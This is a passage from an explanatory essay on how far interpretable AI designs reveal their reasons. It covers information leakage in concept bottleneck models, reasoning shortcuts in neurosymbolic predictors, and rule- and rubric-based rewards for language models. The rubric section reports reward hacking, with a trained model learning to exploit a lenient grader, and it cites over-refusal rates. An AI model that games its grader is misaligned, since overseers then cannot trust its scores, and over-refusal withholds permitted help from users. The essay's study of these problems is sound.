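In the last three rows, true information makes the answers worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the models' own concept scores to 0 or 1 and fed them back as corrections. Like the recruiter's confirmation, this changes no concept from yes to no, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount because the models had been relying on the exact scores. The same happened on two real datasets. Anyone who read these models' concept lists as their reasons for a decision would have been badly misled.

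Who makes the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, the concept that needed correction most often, where it did no better than chance. Two reviewers with the same overall accuracy can therefore be very different safeguards if one is unreliable on the concept that matters most.

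### The case for leaving leakage in

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that may use only its listed concepts will have trouble identifying reptiles if "scales" isn't one of them, and people are unlikely to adopt an inaccurate model.

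Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions. The unnamed part of the representation should hold everything in the input that is relevant to the answer and missing from the concepts (sufficiency), and the information about each concept should stay in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept (localisation). To encourage this, training adds a loss for wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values.

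In one experiment with only 22 concepts, a strict model identified 48% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values, trained with the extra loss, identified 73%, predicted the concepts almost as well, and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the strict model (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

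This is a serious argument, and it seems clearly right that a strict model with an incomplete list doesn't explain the missing part of the task either. But the comparison of weights is weaker than it looks, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and something in those unnamed values presumably accounts for most of the 25-point gain in accuracy. That hardly matters for identifying birds. But a hiring model could give all experienced applicants the same score for experience and record career breaks among its unnamed values. It would be accurate and respond sensibly to corrections, yet still reject people for having taken a break. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that hidden shortcuts can make models unfair but sets the issue aside because it affects neural networks in general, even though it is the main issue for someone trying to identify a model's value judgments.

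*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that task leakage can be useful when concepts are missing, provided it is well controlled, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. This seems sensible, because readers can tell from a separate unnamed channel that something is missing, but can't tell when a score for "experience" tracks another concept. Kalampalikis and colleagues add such a channel and measure how much the predictions depend on it. Any organisation that publishes a concept list could publish that figure too.

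### When a few corrections make things worse

The defence soon needed an amendment, and its author helped to write it. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting change in average loss,

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the loss after those corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the loss before any. They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm. For any amount of harm, one can construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting the concepts causes more harm than that. The reason is that $f$ learns to read the predicted concepts and the unnamed values together, including typical mistakes. Correcting a concept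 without updating the unnamed values can produce a combination that $f$ has never encountered.

In practice, reviewers check a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections, though usually only slightly. A new loss that penalises every harmful step reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the average worst-case harm by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. Harm was more common when the list left out more of what mattered.

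A natural way to read values from a concept layer is to change one concept and see whether the answer changes. Koh and colleagues explained predictions this way, saying for example that "if the model did not think the joint space was too narrow" it would not have predicted severe arthritis. If the altered combination of concepts is unlike anything in training, the new answer may reveal little about how the model treats real patients. A reader could get better evidence by comparing real cases that differ in that concept, where such cases exist.

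The formula measures harm against the recorded answers, which is reasonable when those are bird species, but in the hiring example they are the managers' past decisions. If a recruiter confirms an applicant's experience and the model then invites her despite her career break, the formula counts this as harm because the managers rejected people like her. The new loss would penalise that step, and so train the model to keep rejecting her even after the recruiter's confirmation.

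## Neurosymbolic predictors: correct rules applied to symbols that mean something else

Builders of neurosymbolic predictors often do without the concept labels that most concept bottleneck models learn from, because these labels are expensive to collect. They supply only the rules and the correct answers, from which the network has to learn what each symbol refers to. This allows reasoning shortcuts, in which the network gives symbols the wrong meanings but still reaches correct answers.

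### From image to symbols to answer

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem using a simplified driving task from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labelled with what the car should do. A network takes an image $x$ and gives a probability for each of three symbols: a green light, a red light and a pedestrian. Fixed rules then derive the answer. The car may go if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, and must stop otherwise.

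The network is rarely certain, so the predictor adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that lead to an answer $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Here $c$ runs over the eight combinations, and $p(y \mid c)$ is 1 if the rules derive $y$ from $c$ and 0 if they don't. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.1 for a green light, 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treats the three as independent. Only one combination permits "go" (a green light, no red light and no pedestrian), and its probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.008$. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.992.

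Training adjusts the network to make the correct answers more probable. When the correct answer is "stop", shifting probability from the "go" combination to any of the other seven counts as an improvement.

DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, works this way. Other designs turn the rules into a penalty during training, or replace true and false with degrees of truth. The choice affects how easily the network trains and whether its answers are guaranteed to obey the rules. But designs that derive their answers from the rules all give the same answer when the network is certain about its symbols, so switching between them doesn't remove the problem described next.

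### Confusing pedestrians with red lights

Suppose the network has learned to report a red light when it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when it sees a red light. The table lists all eight combinations.

| In the image | What the network reports | Correct answer | Answer derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | None of the three | Stop | Stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop |
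| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Red light, pedestrian | Pedestrian, red light | Stop | Stop |
| Green light | Green light | Go | Go |
| Green light, red light | Green light, pedestrian | Stop | Stop |
| Green light, pedestrian | Green light, red light | Stop | Stop |
| All three | All three | Stop | Stop |

The model never gives a wrong answer, but if a child steps into the road, the car stops and its explanation cites a red light that isn't there. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the table already contains every possible case.

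Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When a pedestrian is in the road and there is no red light, the network predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. At an empty junction with a red light, the network predicts a pedestrian, so the ambulance waits.

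The network could also have learned to report a red light whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian. In an emergency, an ambulance using that network would not stop for pedestrians. If the network had learned to report a pedestrian in both cases, the ambulance would stop for pedestrians but also wait at every red light. All of these networks give correct answers in the ordinary car, so the training answers don't favour any of them.

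A network can read each of the seven "stop" combinations as any of the seven without changing the answer, which gives $7^7 = 823{,}543$ ways of reading the images, only one of which is correct. This count assumes a network flexible enough to learn any of them, but some will be much easier for a real network to learn than others.

Researchers noticed such failures as early as 2018. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic analysis and concluded that the failures are hard to deal with. They are common in benchmarks, but nobody has good figures for how often they happen in real applications.

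In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the underlying difficulty as the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols come to be connected with the things they are supposed to stand for. In an ordinary logic program, the person who writes `pedestrian(x)` usually also decides when to assert it, so the name matches its use. In a neurosymbolic predictor, the name is only a label for one of the network's outputs, and replacing "pedestrian" with "p7" throughout the rules would not change training.

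### Moral differences that leave no trace in the answers

A red light and a pedestrian are very different reasons to stop. An ambulance may sometimes ignore a red light, whereas a pedestrian is a person who could die. The training answers don't reflect this difference, because both reasons call for the same act. In general, the answers alone can't separate two considerations that always call for the same act in the training data, however different their moral weight.

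Consider an invented monitoring system for a care home, with these rules:

`alert(X) ← distress(X)`

`alert(X) ← damage(X)`

The builders train it on video clips, each marked with whether staff should have received an alert. The network might learn to report "damage" when a resident cries and "distress" when a lamp falls over. The managers read the rules and are glad that distress triggers an alert. Some months later they decide that broken lamps can wait until morning, and turn off the damage rule at night. Their decision is sensible given what the rules appear to mean, but from then on nobody comes when a resident cries at night.

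Writing the moral difference into the rules may not be enough either. A further rule giving distress priority over damage would change an answer only when the two compete, for instance when a single nurse on duty has to choose between rooms. If no training clip shows such a conflict, the answers are the same with or without the rule.

To separate two considerations using answers alone, builders therefore need cases in which the considerations support different acts. Ordinary records may contain few such cases, and the people supplying the answers are more likely to disagree about them. A neurosymbolic system trained only on cases with a consensus, as MedEthEx was, could miss the cases that would have established what its symbols mean.

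### When the answers do fix the meanings

The theory makes precise when correct answers are enough. Let $g$ be the true combination of concepts in an image, and let $\beta(g)$ be the answer that the rules derive from it. Let $\alpha$ describe how the network systematically misreads combinations, so that it reports $\alpha(g)$ instead of $g$. A reasoning shortcut is any $\alpha$ that changes at least one combination and still satisfies

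$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

If no such $\alpha$ exists among those the network can learn, the concepts are identifiable, meaning that a predictor that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the correct concepts. The proof assumes unlimited data, images that determine which concepts are present, and rules that give exactly one answer for each combination. It also assumes that the predictor can't do equally well by hedging between combinations with different answers, an assumption that holds for probabilistic designs such as DeepProbLog.

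The number of shortcuts depends partly on the rules. With two yes-or-no concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, the rule $2C_1 + C_2$ gives a different number for each of the four combinations, so there are no shortcuts. The rule "$C_1$ or $C_2$" gives "yes" for three combinations, so the network can misread these as one another in $3^3 - 1 = 26$ ways and still answer correctly. Ethical verdicts tend to resemble the second case. With ten yes-or-no considerations and only two verdicts, "permissible" and "impermissible", 1,024 combinations share two answers.

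The training data matter too. In a standard test, a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. Suppose the training set contains only $4 + 5 = 9$ and $3 + 2 = 5$. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding $5 + 5 = 10$ and $5 + 3 = 8$ rules out every incorrect reading. The sum of 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

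That argument relies on the network reading each digit separately and in the same way, a restriction that can reduce the number of shortcuts. If the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads both digits together has 15 shortcuts, while one that reads them separately has one, swapping 0 and 1. If the task is to add the digits and the training data include every pair, reading them separately leaves no shortcuts. But builders can use this restriction only if they can isolate the objects in the image, which is much harder in a street scene than with two digits side by side.

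Another way to describe the problem is knowledge complexity, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is the average number of combinations that an answer rules out:

$$KC = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\text{number of combinations } c \text{ incompatible with } y\big].$$

In the driving task, "go" rules out seven of the eight combinations and "stop" rules out one. If the two answers are equally common, the knowledge complexity is $(7 + 1)/2 = 4$. The maximum is 7, reached only if every answer leaves a single combination.

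Yang and colleagues proved that whenever the complexity is below the maximum, a flexible enough network can have zero answer error and unbounded concept error. They measure concept error as the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true combination, so an unbounded error means that the network is almost certain of something false. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, and in practice it might not. But because such a network can exist, nobody can infer from good answers alone that the concepts are even roughly right.

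### Checking a set of rules in advance

Builders may want to test their rules for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a puzzle of matching each of the network's outputs with a concept without breaking any rule. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy them. Specifying that the first output means 0 leaves two assignments, and also specifying what one of the middle outputs means leaves only one.

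Takemura and colleagues show that swapping the meanings of two symbols at a time, to see whether a rule breaks, can miss other changes of meaning that break no rule. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that each is one more than the last, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but moving all three one step around the circle breaks none.

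They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut can be checked against the rules quickly once found, but there may be no comparably short proof that none exists, and every known method for deciding takes impractically long on some inputs. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is believed to be harder, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard.

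These are worst-case results, and many rule sets are easier. For the full driving task, which has 21 symbols, Takemura and colleagues' program took about half a second to find 10,000 shortcuts, the limit they had set. Their repair method repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes the meaning of one symbol that it gets wrong. On the driving task it had to add 21 constraints, one for every symbol, so the rules did not reduce the work of specifying what the symbols meant. This result may be too pessimistic, because they used only a handful of synthetic examples, and the full training data could rule out some of the shortcuts. On a second driving task, neither of their two repair methods succeeded.

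They leave open which kinds of rules guarantee a unique reading. To address this, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries in the rules account for the alternative readings. The "values" in its title are the values a symbol can take, not moral values.

### What a proof about the symbols proves

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system has some property in every case, instead of testing a sample of cases. Neurosymbolic verification extends this to properties that are hard to define in terms of pixels, such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road". A trained network supplies the definition of "pedestrian", and an automated reasoner uses that definition to check the property.

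Suppose an engineer verifies the ambulance whose network swaps pedestrians and red lights, using that same network to define "pedestrian". In an emergency, the rules allow the ambulance to go only if the network reports no pedestrian, so the proof succeeds. But this network reports a pedestrian when there is a red light, so the engineer has actually proved that the ambulance always stops at red lights, even in emergencies, when it was supposed to be allowed to run them. The proof is logically valid, but it does not protect pedestrians.

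Using a different network to define "pedestrian" could expose the mismatch, provided that network's symbols are well grounded. Someone would have to check the grounding against real images, because a proof about the rules cannot establish it.

A network can also satisfy a rule by never triggering it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit recogniser that has no labelled examples of the digit 6. Its builders instead give it the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, in which case it learns nothing about what a 6 looks like. Similarly, an engineer could prove that a care-home system satisfies the rule "if a resident is in distress, call a nurse" even if the system never reports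 distress.

Takemura and Inoue reduce both kinds of failure by tying each network output directly to one logical statement, so that a broken rule produces a correction for the output responsible. They tested this on variants of the digit tasks, where the intended meaning of each symbol is undisputed.

### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. This can remove shortcuts entirely, but in the worst case people have to label every possible combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. Labelling only some concepts may achieve little. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested partial labelling on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of the digit-sum task that includes only some pairs of digits. They labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training data, but DeepProbLog's F1 score for recognising the digits was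 only 1%. Adding a term that encourages the network to use all the digits raised the score to 96%. With the same labels and added term, another design, which uses the rules as a penalty, reached only 31%.

Builders can also edit the rules. In the driving task, they could add a rule that a red light and a green light never appear together. An image of a pedestrian in front of a green light would then expose the swap, because the network would have to report both lights at once. This needs no extra labels, but somebody has to notice which rule is missing, and the new rule has to be true. This one may well be false at a real junction, where a driver can see a red light for one lane and a green light for another. But builders can't change the rules of addition to make digits easier to learn, and ease of learning is a poor reason to change an ethical rule.

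Another option is to train the network on several tasks that share the same symbols. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the two digit sums above, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2. If the network must also output whether the first digit is larger, some shortcuts disappear, but it could still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. They write that requiring the product instead of the comparison leaves only the correct reading. In these two examples, however, the network could still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. Requiring the sum, the product and the comparison together determines every digit.

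In the care home, a useful second task would be deciding whether to call a nurse or the maintenance team, because distress and damage would then lead to different answers. This requires a second set of labels, and someone has to realise that this is the question to ask.

Prototypes need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. The average of the labelled examples of a concept is that concept's prototype. For a new image at point $z$, the probability of concept $c$ depends on the distance to its prototype $m_c$:

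$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}.$$

The sum covers the concepts that exclude one another, such as the ten digits. During training, the rules and each image's resemblance to labelled examples both influence where the image ends up. A model that misreads a 4 may still satisfy the rules, but it would have to place images of a 4 near another digit's prototype. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) similarly describes a single labelled image per digit as breaking the tie between readings that fit the answers equally well.

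The table shows how this changed DeepProbLog's concept F1 score.

| Task | Labelled images | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of handwritten digits (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 10, one per digit | 4% | 96% |
| Patterns of coloured shapes (Kand-Logic) | 9 | 25% | 94% |
| Real driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 126, with 21 yes-or-no labels each | 8% | 16% |

The labels alone don't explain the gain on the digits. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia used the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, to train an ordinary network before adding the rules, its score reached only 55%. But the result on real driving scenes was poor despite 2,646 individual labels, and the scores varied a great deal between runs. On the coloured shapes, the score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled image, and to 42% when two had none.

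The method assumes that examples of a concept resemble one another, which is much less true of the different kinds of harm than of handwritten fours. Whoever picks the examples of harm also decides much of what the word will cover, so an outsider would want to see these prototypes along with the other supplied knowledge.

Methods that need no labels take less work but are less reliable. One requires the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols, which discourages it from using one symbol for two things. It doesn't prevent the network from swapping two symbols, because the image can be reconstructed equally well after the swap. With this method alone, DeepProbLog scored 7% on the digit sums.

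If the system also learns its rules, it can go wrong in more ways, because errors in the symbols and errors in the rules can cancel out. A network might swap the symbols for red and green lights and learn to go on red. A reader would notice that something was wrong with that rule, whereas rules written by people look right whatever the network has learned. Marconato and colleagues report that when the rules are learned, even accurate concepts trained on labels don't guarantee that the system finds the correct rules.

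### Reporting doubt instead of removing it

Builders who lack the resources to remove a shortcut may still be able to show users which symbols it affects. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal predictor as one that divides its probability equally among the readings that the data can't distinguish. Ordinary predictors tend to assign high confidence to just one of them.

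A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to give the right answers while predicting different symbols from one another. It then averages their predictions. Given a pedestrian in front of a green light, some networks might predict a pedestrian and others a red light, so the average is uncertain between the two. All of them predict the green light, because "go" is possible only with a green light and nothing else, so training on the answers fixes that symbol's meaning.

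A single ordinary network can't easily express this kind of doubt, because most designs treat the symbols as independent. Suppose it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. The probability of neither would then be 0.25, so with a green light showing, the car would have a 25% chance of going. The network needs to express that exactly one of the two is present, while leaving open which one. Averaging several networks can do this, and so can a newer method, NeSyDM, which trains a single, more complex network.

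People can also use this uncertainty to decide what to label, concentrating on the images and symbols for which the networks' predictions differ. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than using the uncertainty of a standard predictor.

But a user who learns that "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.5 still has to decide what the ambulance should do. If the ambulance stops at any serious chance of a pedestrian, it will also stop at most red lights, and the emergency rule becomes useless. Someone has to choose how high the probability must be before it stops, which is again the problem of inductive risk.

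### When a shortcut does no harm

Shortcuts don't reduce accuracy on data like the training data. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights is as good as one that doesn't if the builder only wants it to stop and go correctly under the original rules. Some distinctions may never matter, such as which kind of obstacle is blocking the road. Marconato and colleagues also describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. The agent can still learn the task if it confuses the two objects, but the confusion can cause trouble when someone reuses the symbols in another game.

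Compliance with the rules is also unaffected, at least in designs that apply the rules to every answer. But "compliance" means that the answer agrees with the symbols the network outputs. The ambulance that drives at a pedestrian complies, because its network's output indicated that nobody was there. A guarantee of compliance therefore covers less than most people would expect from reading the rule.

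A shortcut is harmless as long as the rules and driving conditions stay the same and nobody relies on the explanations. These limits may be acceptable for a component that only has to produce accurate answers, but they are a poor fit for a system that people chose because they wanted to read its reasons and correct its rules.

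## Scoring language models by named criteria

Language models usually learn what people prefer from a single score. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The score isn't broken down by reason, so if the trained model turns out preachy, nobody can point to the part of the score that rewarded preaching.

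Some developers now split this judgment into written criteria that people can read, such as "contains a short apology". A second language model, the grader, assesses whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula or a set of logical rules combines the results. The same design can check finished answers against a policy. The criteria correspond to a rule learner's predicates, and the grader determines which answers they apply to.

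### Rule-based rewards

An early version came from OpenAI, where Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used it to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. They wrote 21 yes-or-no propositions about answers. Given a prompt $p$ and an answer $c$, the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities, along with a few combinations of them, are the features $\phi_i$ in the total reward:

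$$R_{\text{tot}}(p, c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p, c) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(p, c).$$

The first term is the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, so part of the total is still a black box.

The team fitted the weights $w_i$ to a ranking of different kinds of answer. For a request the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer with forbidden content. The fitting procedure penalises every pair in which the better answer's total doesn't exceed the worse one's by at least 1.

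Several value judgments are easy to find in this system. For example, its rules require an answer about self-harm to encourage the user to seek professional help, but class the same encouragement as undesirable in a flat refusal to help with a crime. Mu and colleagues don't discuss who should make these judgments. They assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and produced a policy.

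In a human evaluation, the resulting model refused 3% of acceptable requests and gave unsafe answers to 3% of the others. A model trained on human safety ratings gave no unsafe answers but refused 15% of acceptable requests. The evaluators were researchers on the team who knew the policy well, so the results are good evidence that the method enforces the policy, but they don't show whether the policy itself is good.

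### A stricter reading of "judgmental"

One of the 21 propositions is that an answer contains judgmental language, which "criticizes the user's request or their moral or ethical values". Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the chatbot produces two possible refusals:

- Answer A: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that, because it could get people killed."
- Answer B: "I can't help with that."

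The table scores them with invented weights and probabilities, assuming that the ordinary reward model rates both answers equally.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it can't comply | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a short apology | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judgmental, on a lenient reading | −2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Judgmental, on a strict reading | −2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Total on the lenient reading** | | **2.8** | **2.0** |
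| **Total on the strict reading** | | **1.4** | **2.0** |

Response A ranks higher on the lenient reading because it apologises, but response B ranks higher on the strict reading, which counts mentioning deaths as a reproach. The ranking changes once the grader's probability for A passes 0.5, even though the weights and the wording of the criterion stay the same. A model trained on the strict reading would learn to refuse without giving moral reasons.

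OpenAI's researchers seem to have applied their definition of "judgy" fairly strictly. The example they give beside the definition, "That request is reprehensible," is harsh. But elsewhere they label as "judgy" a refusal that apologises, says the chatbot doesn't want to provide information about dangerous weapons, and offers to help with anything that doesn't threaten people's lives. Many readers of the definition would probably not have given that answer the same label.

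The largest grader agreed with the researchers' own labels 91% of the time on this criterion and 94% on average across all the criteria. The smallest averaged 44%. The researchers had labeled 518 answers and also used those labels to tune the grader's instructions, so an outsider would need to see the labels to know which interpretation of the criterion the grader had learned.

### Reward models with named attributes

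Another approach keeps the reward model but makes it output several named scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which rates an answer on 19 attributes and combines the ratings using weights that depend on the prompt. A separate neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units sets these weights. Because the weights vary, *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a toolkit for examining reward models, warns that treating ArmoRM as having one fixed direction of preference would be misleading.

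Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the concept bottleneck design to the same problem. Their reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is the score for one of ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and safety, and $w_k(x)$ is the weight that a learned function gives the concept for that prompt.

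Changing the weights can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the first wins by 0.75 to 0.59. With the weights swapped, the second wins by 0.71 to 0.55. A reader can see which weights the model used for any given prompt, but the policy for choosing them is inside a network. So there is no written rule for when safety should outweigh helpfulness, which is probably what most people would want to know about such a model.

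The concept names don't show that the labels came from GPT-4o, a language model, which judged which of two answers was more honest, more helpful and so on. The honesty score therefore reflects GPT-4o's judgments of honesty. Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM for repeated concept definitions, uneven labelling across datasets and a lack of tests of the individual concepts. They report how accurately their own model predicts its concept labels. In their experiments, choosing more informative labels improved this accuracy but barely changed how accurately the model predicted which answer people would prefer. Good predictions of preference therefore don't show that the concepts have their intended meanings. The model also trains both of its parts together and passes on real-valued scores, conditions that allowed leakage in the image models discussed earlier.

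### A rubric for every prompt

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for one prompt at a time. A rubric for a question about chest pain might require the answer to mention calling an ambulance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for the reward,

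$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\, w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe things to avoid, so the answer earns those points when they are absent.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses four grades of importance, with weights assigned by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. It phrases pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". Under these weights, leaving out one essential point lowers an answer's score more than including misinformation does. Anyone who reads the weights can see this, whether or not it was intended, and changing it would take a few seconds.

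Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which performed best overall. They recommend choosing between the single rating and the explicit sum according to the application, since the sum is easier to interpret but can be brittle. With the single rating, a reader knows what the grader was told to consider but not how it weighed the criteria against each other.

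Language models wrote most of these rubrics. The medical set covers about 20,000 prompts with 7 to 20 criteria each, or roughly 140,000 to 400,000 criteria in total. Anyone could dispute any one of them, but nobody is likely to read them all. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics written by one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those written by other models, so the choice of model may matter as well.

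A model trained on a rubric can also learn to exploit the grader's leniency. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with a panel of three stronger models, and agreement on individual criteria ranged from 62% to 93%. They trained a model on medical questions using GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker graders. Early in training, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had just started crediting. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

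Stronger and weaker graders made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered roughly the right topic. In each case the grader read a written requirement leniently, and a reader could not tell from the rubric which reading the grader had used.

A stronger grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical experiment with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. A plausible reason, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but haven't tested directly, is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In the rubrics they analysed, 90% of the weight was for including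 something, and only 9% was for correctness or things to avoid. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead someone. *Autorubric* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment, where answers improved most on style and format criteria and still failed some factual ones.

### Translating a policy into logic

Developers often enforce a written policy by putting it in a language model's instructions, which *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls policy-as-prompt. The alternative is to translate the policy into formal logic and use a theorem prover to check each answer against it.

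Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has sold a service of this kind since August 2025. Customers upload their rules, and the service converts them into logical rules that connect variables, each with a name, type and description. AWS displays the logical rules in ordinary language so that people without training in logic can correct them. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a language model writes the formal version.

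Suppose an employer's handbook says that staff may take paid leave to care for a close relative. The translation might be

`paid_leave ← cares_for_close_relative`

with the variable described as "true if the employee is caring for a spouse, parent or child". An employee asks about leave to look after the aunt who raised her, and a chatbot replies that she isn't entitled to it. If nothing else in the policy grants her leave, the checker will confirm the chatbot's answer. The inference is sound, but the handbook never said that an aunt can't be a close relative. The translation did, in a description that the employer may have approved without thinking of such a case.

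The translator runs again when the question arrives, to turn the employee's message into values for the variables. If she had written that her aunt "has always been my mother, really", a language model would have to decide whether `cares_for_close_relative` is true before the theorem prover could start.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. The accompanying paper, *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*, reports soundness above 99% on datasets the system had not trained on, which roughly means that it very rarely approves an answer it should reject. These figures are impressive for policies with a definite meaning, such as a rule that passengers on cancelled flights get refunds, but the aunt's case has no agreed answer against which to measure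 accuracy. Customers also choose how cautious the checker is by adjusting its confidence threshold, which AWS describes as control over "validation strictness".

*LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks whether an AI agent's proposed actions comply with a policy, acknowledges this limit by describing its guarantees as "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs". It also mentions work on detecting translations that are wrong but still lead to the right verdicts, a problem much like reasoning shortcuts.

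Ambiguity affects even the data that researchers use to test translators. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English requirements into a logic for describing sequences of events. Before testing it, the researchers removed 48% of the data in the standard benchmarks because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. *NeuroSTAR* was 96% and 100% accurate on the two strictest remaining sets. When the researchers applied it to driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, which is also the hardest kind of omission to notice in a rule learner.

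### How far the wording settles the verdict

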